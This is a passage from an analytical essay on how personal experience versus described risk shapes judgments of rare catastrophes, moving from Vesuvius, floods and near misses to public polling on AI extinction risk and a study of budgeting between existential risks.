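Nearly 800,000 people live in the area at greatest risk from an eruption of Mount Vesuvius. Volcanologists have warned them, and residents can receive money if they move away. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that safe experience helps explain why so many stay. The volcano last erupted in March 1944, so most residents have never seen it erupt.

To illustrate what a long quiet period might lead someone to believe, Hertwig and Wulff use Laplace's rule of succession, which they admit is a simplification. The rule starts by treating every possible probability of an eruption as equally likely. After n quiet days and no eruptions, the probability that the next day will also be quiet is

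(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Twenty years is about 7,305 days, so a resident who has lived there that long can be more than 99.9% sure of a quiet day tomorrow. But the same rule gives a very different answer for a longer period. The probability that the next m days will all be quiet is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The probability of another twenty quiet years is only about 50%. The rule doesn't use what geologists know about Vesuvius, so neither figure is a forecast. But the figures show that the same quiet record can justify confidence about tomorrow and not about the next two decades. Residents who think about one day at a time may never consider the longer period.

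Residents may also have considered the warning and decided to stay. Leaving could mean giving up a job, a home and nearby relatives, and the payment may not cover those losses. Some may feel attached to the place where their family has always lived. Others may trust scientists to detect an eruption in time for an evacuation, or distrust the officials who want them to go. A resident with any of these reasons could fully accept the warning. Researchers would need to compare people with similar ties and potential losses but different experience of eruptions to tell how much safe experience contributes to the decision to stay.

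Floods offer a longer record because many generations may live beside the same river. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of 1,300 settlements in which people moved to safer ground after major floods but returned towards the river in the second generation. By then, many of the people deciding where to live would have known of the flood only from their elders. This fits the idea that a description handed down within a community influences people less than living through a flood.

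Yet land beside a river also offers water, fertile soil and easy transport. As a settlement grows, the safer land may fill up, and people may come to trust new flood defences. These factors could bring people back even if they remembered the flood perfectly. The timing of their return suggests that memory fades, but timing alone cannot distinguish fading memory from a growing need for land.

Repeated alarms without harm may have a similar effect to quiet years. Between 1984 and March 2020, North Korea carried out 147 missile tests, and Hertwig and Wulff suggest that this history helps explain why many South Koreans pay little attention to new ones. Ignoring them may be sensible, since a test is not an attack and most people can do nothing useful about it. South Koreans responded quickly to COVID-19, after a dangerous outbreak of a related virus in 2015, so they were not indifferent to danger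 in general.

Yechiam, Barron and Erev proposed in 2005 that personal experience contributes to different patterns of response to rare terrorist attacks. Someone who lives in an affected city makes many safe journeys through it, while someone abroad may know the city mainly through news of the attacks. If the laboratory pattern applies, the resident will give the danger less weight than a potential visitor does.

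Differences in how easily people can avoid a threatened place could produce the same result. A tourist can choose another destination, but a resident still has to get to work. Residents may also know which places to avoid, trust the local security services or refuse on principle to let terrorists change their lives. A comparison between residents and tourists therefore cannot isolate the effect of experience unless it accounts for how easily each group could stay away.

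People sometimes avoid a rare risk even after a great deal of safe experience. In the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Liang and colleagues cite research by Gerd Gigerenzer, who found that this led to substantially more deaths in road accidents than if those people had flown. Many of them must have taken safe flights before, and few could have experienced a hijacking directly. But they had seen that such an attack was possible, and they had no long record of safe flights since then. They could also avoid flying without giving up their trip, whereas a family near Vesuvius would have to give up its home.

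## Catastrophes with no precedent

Vesuvius has erupted often enough that geologists can tell residents who have never seen an eruption what another would do. For a catastrophe with no precedent, people have only forecasts and the years in which it did not happen. Whether the research on description and experience applies to such a catastrophe depends on whether those forecasts count as description and those years as experience.

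### Four states of knowledge

Hertwig and Wulff distinguish four states of knowledge that a person can be in when facing a risk. They use the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella as their example:

- Description only: a first-time parent has read about the vaccine's rare side effects but has no experience of them.
- Experience only: a doctor ignores the statistics and relies on memories of past patients.
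- Both: a doctor knows the statistics and has also given the vaccine many times.
- Neither: nobody has seen the possible outcomes or can describe how likely they are.

Experiments have studied people who have a description of a risk, experience of it, or both, but Hertwig and Wulff write that research on the gap does not address people who have neither. They call this state unmeasurable uncertainty. Scientists in Wuhan may have been in this state when they received the first reports of COVID-19. They could not reliably tell who had the disease, and they had no data for estimating how fast it spread or how often it killed. They could compare it with diseases they knew, but the common cold suggested a mild illness and MERS, a much deadlier coronavirus disease, suggested a dangerous one.

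Doctors left that state as they treated patients and counted cases. The four states therefore describe a person at a particular time, and two people can be in different states about the same hazard.

### Where an unprecedented catastrophe belongs

An unprecedented catastrophe looks like an obvious case of "neither", but its place depends on whether forecasts of it and years without it count:

| | A disputed forecast counts as a description | A disputed forecast does not count |
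|---|---|---|
| Years without the catastrophe count as experience | Both | Experience only |
| Years without the catastrophe do not count | Description only | Neither |

Anyone who cites the description–experience gap to argue that the public gives a catastrophe too much or too little weight has already taken a position on both questions.

Hertwig and Wulff count harmless exposure as experience. A doctor who has given a thousand injections without seeing a seizure has experience of the risk, and so does someone who has spent twenty quiet years near Vesuvius. This makes sense because any of those injections could have caused a seizure. By the same reasoning, a year without a catastrophe is informative only if the catastrophe could have happened that year. Nobody can learn anything about the risk of nuclear war from 1930, when nuclear weapons did not exist. People may still take comfort from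 such years, and that comfort affects their behaviour, so a psychologist might count those years as experience even though a statistician would not.

Forecasts are harder to classify. Hertwig and Wulff count a warning that secondhand smoke is harmful as a description, even though it gives no probability. By that standard, a disputed forecast is also a description. But they reserve "neither" (no description and no experience) for cases in which nobody can describe the probabilities, and that may be true when experts reject a forecast.

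Four hazards show how much turns on these choices.

Supervolcanoes fit "description only" fairly well. Geologists can date the deposits of enormous past eruptions and estimate how often they happen, so readers can look up an estimate, but no living person has been through one. A lifetime without such an eruption is almost no evidence about the risk, because the eruptions are many thousands of years apart.

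People judging the risk of nuclear war can draw to some extent on both description and experience. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have described what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and most people alive today have lived their whole lives under the threat of a larger war that has not happened. But the survivors' accounts concern two bombs, and experts do not agree on the probability of a war with thousands of them.

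People can go from having neither descriptions nor experience of a new virus to having both within a year. What they have at the start depends on how broadly one defines the hazard. At the beginning of December 2019, almost nobody had experience of COVID-19, but South Koreans had recent experience of MERS, and libraries held many descriptions of earlier pandemics.

AI catastrophe is the hardest to place. Someone who uses AI every day and has read warnings about it seems to have both experience and a description, but by strict standards has neither, and the research makes no prediction for that case. The warnings mostly concern systems more capable than the ones that person has used, so the harmless days may be a sample of a different risk. Experts also disagree about the probability. Someone who uses a chatbot at work and has never come across a warning has only experience, and someone who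 reads the warnings but avoids AI has only a description.

### What a clean record proves

If uneventful years do count as evidence, it matters how much they should reassure people. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI into wide use, came out in November 2022, so most people have had about four years of experience with such systems. If each year carries the same independent risk p of a catastrophe, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that gives the chance of missing an event in a sample.

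| Annual risk | Chance of four years without a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 10% |

Four years without a catastrophe are almost as likely at an annual risk of 1% as at 0.1%, although the two risks differ greatly over a century. Someone who initially thought the two equally plausible would be 50.9% confident in the lower one after those four years. At the usual 5% significance level, four such years rule out only annual risks above about 53%.

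It would take 77 years without a catastrophe to make that record twice as likely under an annual risk of 0.1% as under an annual risk of 1%. The world has gone that long without a nuclear war since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country to test a nuclear weapon.

Laplace's rule of succession is much less reassuring here than it was for the resident near Vesuvius, who could be almost certain of a quiet day tomorrow. After four clean years (n = 4), the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 5/6, or about 83%, that the fifth will also be clean, and so about a 17% chance of catastrophe that year.

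That figure comes largely from the rule's starting assumption that every probability is equally likely. With no record at all, the rule gives an even chance of catastrophe in the first year, or on the first day if one counts in days. Someone who began with an average estimate of 1%, and held it about as firmly as if it came from a century of observation, would lower it to only 0.96% after four clean years. The same record can therefore lead to a forecast of 17% or of less than 1%, depending on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

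The rule also assumes that the unknown probability stays the same from year to year. This may be roughly true of side effects from an unchanged vaccine. It is a poor assumption for a technology that changes quickly, because the risk could rise or fall without any catastrophe occurring.

Laplace's rule also doesn't account for how bad the event would be. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky retells a story from the writer Nassim Taleb about a trader who made close to $80 million over six years without a bad quarter, then lost $300 million at once. After 24 good quarters, Laplace's rule would have given a 96% chance of another. But with average profits of about $3.3 million a quarter, a 4% chance of losing $300 million was still a bad bet. The trader is a selected example, since stories about traders who avoided such a loss are less likely to be told.

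### What survivors cannot have seen

A clean record is also a poor guide to risk when the event would leave nobody to record it. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 1% annual risk of extinction, about 366 would still have inhabitants after 100 years. At 0.1%, about 905 would. A historian on any surviving planet would find no past extinction there, whatever the risk had been.

Philosophers disagree about what the historian should conclude. Some argue that the record is no evidence, because no historian could have found a different one. Others argue that survival is still evidence for the lower risk, because more planets survive when the risk is lower. The dispute makes little practical difference to a record of four years, which would barely change anyone's estimate even if it counted fully as evidence.

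Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. Humanity may have come closest about 75,000 years ago, when the Toba supervolcano erupted in Indonesia. According to research Yudkowsky cites, the eruption may have left only a few thousand people alive, though archaeologists have since disputed how many died. It happened long before writing, and nobody today remembers it as a warning.

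Some global catastrophes, such as the death or permanent disempowerment of a large part of humanity, would leave people who knew what had happened. The absence of such catastrophes from history is therefore ordinary, though weak, evidence that they are unlikely.

### Smaller disasters as an upper limit

When a catastrophe has no precedent, people may judge its risk from smaller disasters of a similar kind. This can be useful. For example, a hydrologist can fit a curve to the sizes of past floods and extend it to estimate how likely floods larger than any on record are. But people may also treat the worst disaster they have seen as the worst that can happen.

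The geographer Robert Kates described this in 1962, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Kates calls people on flood plains "very much prisoners of their experience", who prepare for losses about as large as those of recent floods. Later research by Kates and two other geographers found that dams and levees can make the problem worse. Floods become less frequent, people take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does far more damage. For example, a town might lose $1 million a year to small floods until it builds a levee that stops all but one flood every 50 years. If people then build on the protected land and that one flood costs $100 million, the average annual loss doubles to $2 million, even though most residents have gone decades without a flood.

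Successful vaccination removes people's experience of a disease in a similar way. Hertwig and Wulff call this the "curse of success". Most parents in recent generations have never seen measles, and they can conclude from this either that the vaccine works or that the disease is nothing to worry about. In the first half of 2019, health authorities in 182 countries recorded 364,808 measles cases, the most since 2006.

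In the insurance experiments, some people paid far more than the expected loss to avoid a loss they had not suffered. *Availability*, an online essay about memory and the judgment of risk, therefore overgeneralizes when it claims that people give zero probability to events that have never happened because no example comes to mind.

There is recent evidence on what repeated small disasters do to people's attitudes. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, surveyed 533 households in five Chinese cities where freezing rain can cut off power and block roads. They used a statistical model to estimate how attitudes and preparations varied with past experience:

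| Experience of freezing rain | Likely to see it as routine and manageable | Likely to be well prepared with supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A few events, little disruption | 17% | 16% |
| Repeated events, little disruption | 75% | 12% |
| Repeated events, severe disruption | About 0% | 42% |

Repeated mild events were associated with a very large difference in attitude but only a small one in preparation. Part of the difference in attitude may come from the questionnaire, which asked whether repeated mild events had made freezing rain seem familiar or manageable. Someone who had been through only one or two could hardly agree. Cheng and colleagues also recruited whoever was willing to take part and questioned them once, so they cannot tell whether mild events caused the attitude. Households in the severe cases had also experienced freezing rain repeatedly but did not regard it as routine, so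 how often people encounter a hazard seems to matter less than how badly it affected them.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. People can learn from it without the harm of a real catastrophe, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers tend to judge near misses as successes and so feel safer after them.

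Feeling safer after a near miss is a mistake if luck prevented the disaster. If half of the hurricanes on a certain course turn away before reaching a town, the next one has an even chance of hitting it, however many have missed. Feeling safer is more reasonable when a defence prevented the disaster, because a levee holding against a record flood is evidence that the levee works.

How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Expertise offers limited protection. Newswise's *Disaster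 near misses can produce sense of security* describes related research in which both risk professionals and the general public became less careful after near misses.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had come close but done no harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than those who knew of no earlier hurricane or those who had heard about a near miss with obvious signs of harm. The harmless near miss seemed to discourage protection by making people more optimistic. In *Close encounters*, a later account of the research, Dillon suggests that near misses change how dangerous a hazard seems rather than how likely people think it is. If so, a survey that measured only perceived probability could miss the effect.

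Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations, and the evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina, where many people evacuated in 1996 before Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. The needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 people in Florida in 2019 while Dorian was heading towards them, and questioned 255 of them again some months after it had missed the state. They were less worried about flooding the second time. Since the earlier interviews took place with a major hurricane offshore, this would probably have happened even if the near miss had taught them nothing. A measurement from before the storm would have shown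 whether their worry fell below its normal level.

Meteorologists can estimate how close a hurricane came to causing a disaster. Nobody can do this with confidence for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody knows which further steps would have led to it. People can read the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as evidence that leaders pull back from nuclear war or that the world was lucky, and they can disagree about AI incidents in the same way.

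### Other people's disasters

People can also learn from disasters that happened to others. Behavioral Scientist's *The Way We Process Risks Can Keep Us in Harm’s Way* (2018) quotes the mayor of St. Petersburg, Florida, who believed that residents took warnings about Hurricane Irma seriously because they had just seen Hurricane Harvey flood Houston. In Texas, online searches for flood insurance rose more than thirtyfold in the week Harvey struck, too late to help people whose homes had already flooded. According to the article, such attention is likely to fade quickly.

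The mayor's impression is weak evidence, because Irma was a very powerful storm and might have frightened people even without Harvey. In the village experiments that Liang and colleagues analysed, a disaster in another village had no detectable effect on whether people moved. Still, Floridians could watch the flood in Houston on television. People judging an unprecedented catastrophe have only fiction or memories of smaller events.

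### Simulated experience

Simulations let people gain experience without waiting for the event. They also let researchers study how people prepare for one. *Dynamic Simulation of Hurricane Risk Response* (2013) points out that real hurricanes are too rare to offer many chances to observe this.

Some simulations let people sample outcomes, as in the laboratory gambles. Hertwig and Wulff describe an experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues in which students in Germany divided $100 between a safe fund and a risky one. One group read the expected return. Another used a tool that drew possible returns at random from a distribution based on historical data and gradually plotted them on a graph. The students who used the tool put more money into the risky fund and estimated its expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the sampling from that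 of the graph, but it suggests that people can learn about odds from a simulation without becoming more fearful.

A simulation can also give people a misleading sample. In *Changing Gambling Behavior through Experiential Learning*, Abel, Cole and Zia (2021) tested a dice game in South Africa with 840 people (according to the World Bank). Players rolled one die until they got a six, then two dice until they got two sixes together. They then learned that winning the national lottery was as unlikely as rolling nine sixes with nine dice, a chance of about 1 in 10 million.

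*Debiasing on a Roll*, an earlier version of the research, reports that over the following year, players who had needed more rolls than most to get two sixes were less likely to play the lottery than people who had not played the dice game. Players who had needed fewer rolls were more likely to play it, even though everyone had heard the same fact about nine dice.

Honest sampling is even harder for very rare disasters, because an accurate simulation mostly shows nothing happening. At an annual risk of 0.1%, a user would need to see 693 simulated years to have a 50% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. A computer can simulate those years quickly, but the user would see a long series of safe years, and in other experiments this encouraged people to take risks.

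Designers can show everyone a simulated disaster. In *After the virtual flood*, people who had experienced a flood in virtual reality invested more in protection in an investment game than people who had not. Their investment seemed to fall after four weeks, but the drop could have been due to chance.

In *Virtual Flood Experience Enhances Preparedness Through Emotional and Neural Engagement*, Fujimi, Kochiyama and colleagues (2026) compared official flood maps with computer-generated videos of Osaka's streets under water, seen from the viewpoint of someone standing there. They divided 1,000 Osaka residents into four groups, two of which saw ordinary street scenes or plain maps for comparison. On a four-point scale, fear averaged 3.09 after the flood videos and 2.22 after the flood maps. Intentions to prepare, such as by packing an emergency bag or buying insurance, rose by 0.45 points on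 a six-point scale after the videos and by 0.27 after the maps. The flood-video and flood-map groups did not differ detectably in how likely they thought a flood was or how much damage they expected.

The videos made people much more afraid and slightly more willing to prepare, apparently without changing their estimate of the risk. Fujimi and colleagues measured intentions straight after the videos, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone went on to prepare. *Bridging the Awareness–Action Gap in Disaster Preparedness*, a study of nursing students who experienced disasters in virtual reality, found that greater awareness did not always change behaviour and that repeated exposure could reduce the sense of urgency.

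A simulation depends on its author's assumptions. Seven experts helped Fujimi and colleagues match the videos to the predictions on official hazard maps. If those maps underestimate the depth of the water, the videos will too, and viewers will have no way of noticing. The investment tool drew on past returns, so it could not prepare anyone for a crash worse than the data allowed for.

Designers of flood and earthquake simulators can compare their work with real floods and earthquakes. The designer of a simulated AI catastrophe would have to decide how it begins, how fast it spreads and whether anyone can stop it, with no real case to check those decisions against. Someone who went through the simulation might remember it as vividly as a real event, but would have learned only what the designer believed about the risk, as they would from a written description.

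## What people say about AI catastrophe

Pollsters often ask the public about AI catastrophe, but their questions measure different things. Some measure how probable people think it is, and others measure how much they worry about it, what priority they give it among other problems, which policies they want governments or companies to adopt, or what action they take themselves.

News reports tend to blur these measures, even though someone who thinks a risk is moderate may not be afraid of it. In mid-September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) seems to describe the same poll but reports the answers as fear. Landymore (2026) also seems to describe it, under the headline *The Majority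 of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

### One survey, several measures

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults on several of these measures and adjusted the results to represent all US adults.

| Measure | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability | How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 10 years? | 9% said at least moderately likely |
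| Estimated probability | How likely is it in the next 50 years? | 22% said at least moderately likely |
| Comparison with other threats | Which of several threats is most likely to cause extinction? | 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war |
| Worry | How much do you worry in daily life about AI's negative effects? | 28% said a fair amount or more |
| Support for policy | Should there be a pause on some kinds of AI research? | 51% in favour, 25% against |
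| Support for policy | Should a federal agency regulate AI, as one does drugs? | 70% said yes, 21% said no |

If 51% of adults supported a pause and only 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, at least 29% must have supported a pause without thinking extinction that likely. Support for restricting AI is therefore a poor guide to how many people expect a catastrophe.

Earlier that month, YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The total of 46% is well above the 28% in the Rethink Priorities survey who worried a fair amount, although that question covered every negative effect of AI, not only extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that people can take "concerned" to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would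 be or how anxious they feel. Nearly everyone would consider extinction bad, so a person who rarely thinks about AI could truthfully say they are concerned.

### Estimates of the probability

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. Five people who answered 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%, for example, would produce the same three figures. A writer can therefore make the public seem calm or alarmed by choosing which figure to quote.

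The high answers are hard to interpret. Some people may have meant them literally, while others may have said 50% because they had no idea. The estimates also differ from the decision weights in the gambles, because the survey didn't ask anyone to make a choice. Nobody knows the true probability, so the figures can't be used to tell whether the public overestimates it.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When YouGov asked in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time limit, 17% said very likely and 27% somewhat likely. That 44% total is twice the share who told Rethink Priorities that extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years. Some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future, though the two polls also offered different answer options.

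Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2023 median, because "likely" could mean a 30% chance to one voter and an 80% chance to another.

People are also much less likely to mention AI if nobody suggests it to them. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. An estimated 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov gave people a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. They could choose up to three threats but seem to have chosen about two on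 average, so the higher figure for AI is not simply the result of people picking more threats.

One explanation is that AI catastrophe seldom comes to mind but seems plausible once someone mentions it, much as naming the causes of an accident can make the accident seem more likely. Another is that some people think of it but feel silly writing it down. The April 2023 survey provides slight evidence for this. On average, respondents guessed that 18% of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, twice the share who said so themselves. They may have been hiding their own views or just misjudging everyone else's.

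### How high people rank it

A person can expect a catastrophe and still put other problems first. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but left it out of their top two. They made up more than 90% of the voters who thought extinction likely.

Jain's title goes too far in concluding that these voters "don't care". With only two choices, someone struggling to pay rent and medical bills has none left for AI. A voter may also expect the catastrophe to be far off or believe that no politician can prevent it.

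AI seems a much higher priority when people do not have to rank it above other concerns. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling for the world to give extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The following month, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Respondents could agree without saying what should receive less attention.

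In a follow-up study, 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more. Rethink Priorities reports that 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought people would keep AI under control. Some thought AI was not a threat yet but might become one. People who give AI risk a low priority therefore do not always think the risk is low.

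### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. No AI catastrophe had occurred, so Coxon's warning was a new description of a danger the public had not experienced.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

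Quinnipiac's higher figure may not mean that the warning caused a large increase in worry, because YouGov had asked a different question. In March 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that technology in general would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival. Something can threaten human survival without ending it, so more people could be expected to say yes to Quinnipiac's question even if nobody had changed their mind.

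Quinnipiac asked a different question both before and after the warning, which allows a better comparison. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The warning did not noticeably change this opinion, though it may have made people more worried about human survival.

Since 2023, worry about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in September 2026, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The two groups may have heard different warnings or trusted different people. President Donald Trump, for example, has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage.

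Support for restrictions was broader. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In a CBS News poll published on 18 September (*Will AI harm humans?*), Americans also preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

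People can have many reasons for thinking AI is moving too fast. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own. The 64% therefore doesn't measure how many people fear a catastrophe.

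Even those who worry about human survival may not be thinking of AI that acts on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

### Action

Answering a poll takes little effort, and none of these surveys recorded whether people later wrote to a politician, joined a campaign or gave money. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper about how to win public support for limits on AI, argues that talking directly about extinction will not build the movement needed to demand those limits. If that is right, a warning could raise people's estimates of the risk and their worry without changing what they do.

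It is also unclear how someone who fears an AI catastrophe would act. In the gambles, a participant who feared the large loss could avoid it by pressing the other button. But one person giving up a chatbot would barely change the danger of an AI catastrophe, so continued use is weak evidence that people are unafraid. Supporting regulation is closer to buying insurance, except that people who support it in a poll do not have to pay for it.

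In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If harmless use had reassured people, one would expect the opposite. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, and the people who tried such tools first may have been the ones who read most about them. Non-users were also less concerned about some other threats, so part of the difference probably had nothing to do with AI.

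### What warnings change

Because researchers decide who reads what in an experiment, they can separate a warning's effect from that of other news, which polls taken after the warning cannot do. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about the benefits of AI.

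Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but no less alert to present problems. Critics had suspected that dramatic scenarios would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. Even after reading about a future catastrophe, participants remained more worried about biased decisions and job losses.

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test for distraction, so the results do not show why present harms worried people more. People may think these harms more likely, or worry more about a danger to themselves than about one to everybody. They have also heard of real cases, and some have experienced these harms themselves. Data from Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey fit this explanation, since worry about AI in daily life was more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests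 that job losses are easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may feel more able to do something about them.

Everyday use of chatbots may also teach people about some dangers of AI but not others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States about failures of AI chatbots. Most knew about failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as the way a developer collects data. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can come across invented facts without ever seeing how the data was collected. The survey did not test where people's knowledge came from. An AI catastrophe would be even further from their experience with chatbots than these earlier problems are.

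People who choose to hear a longer warning may respond more strongly. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After he had spoken for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections in a 35-minute conversation with him, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded.

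The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median can jump by 20 points if a few people near the middle move up one range. The mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. People who had known the least about the subject changed their answers the most.

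| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Nothing happened during the event to make a catastrophe more likely, so the change came from hearing arguments. It could still be rational, because a newcomer may have heard a good argument for the first time. The fall among experts came from two people changing their answers and could easily be chance.

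The audience was also not typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts human extinction, and their median estimate before the talk was already more than three times the public's in 2023. Ninety-three percent agreed with the CAIS statement before the talk and 96% afterwards. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The event is evidence that an hour of argument can shift the estimates of some interested newcomers, but not that it would shift the public's by 20 points.

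### The public and the experts

AI experts are more optimistic than the public, at least about AI's everyday effects. In September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Rob Wiblin about surveys of more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Fifty-six percent of the public and 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses. The experts were also much more willing to trust AI with important decisions.

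These figures measure worry and trust, so they don't show who thinks a catastrophe is more likely. The closest comparison of probability estimates comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares cite. In that survey, 1,321 researchers answered the question that the Harvard survey later adapted. Their median probability of extinction or severe permanent disempowerment was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, both lower than the public's median of 15% and mean of 26%.

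The researchers' question covered more outcomes than extinction and set no deadline, which should have raised their answers. The difference in opinion may therefore be larger than the figures suggest, but this difference does not prove that the public is wrong. Kestin and Soares point out that researchers may know more about the technical difficulties, which could raise their estimates. They add that people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid careers in it, which would lower researchers' average estimate.

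Much of what the public knows about AI catastrophe comes from fiction. When Pew asked people to describe the main risks of AI in their own words, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam said that films had prepared people to fear AI but not smartphones. Still, Pew's respondents more often feared that AI would weaken people's abilities and relationships than that it would cause a catastrophe.

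Experts also seem to overestimate how much experience the public has with AI. Nearly 80% thought people in the United States interacted with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. Some people use AI without knowing it, so the 27% figure may be too low. In 2025, about a third of US adults had tried ChatGPT, twice the share in 2023.

### Dividing a budget between risks

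Pollsters rarely ask how much to spend on one catastrophe rather than another. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave this problem to 2,072 people in the United States. Each participant imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent risks, any of which could end humanity. They knew the current probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. Their task was to maximise the chance that humanity would survive all three.

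Suppose humanity's chance of surviving risk i is sᵢ if nobody spends anything on it, and that spending the whole budget would raise this chance by aᵢ. If vᵢ is the share of the budget that goes to that risk, the chance of surviving all three is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

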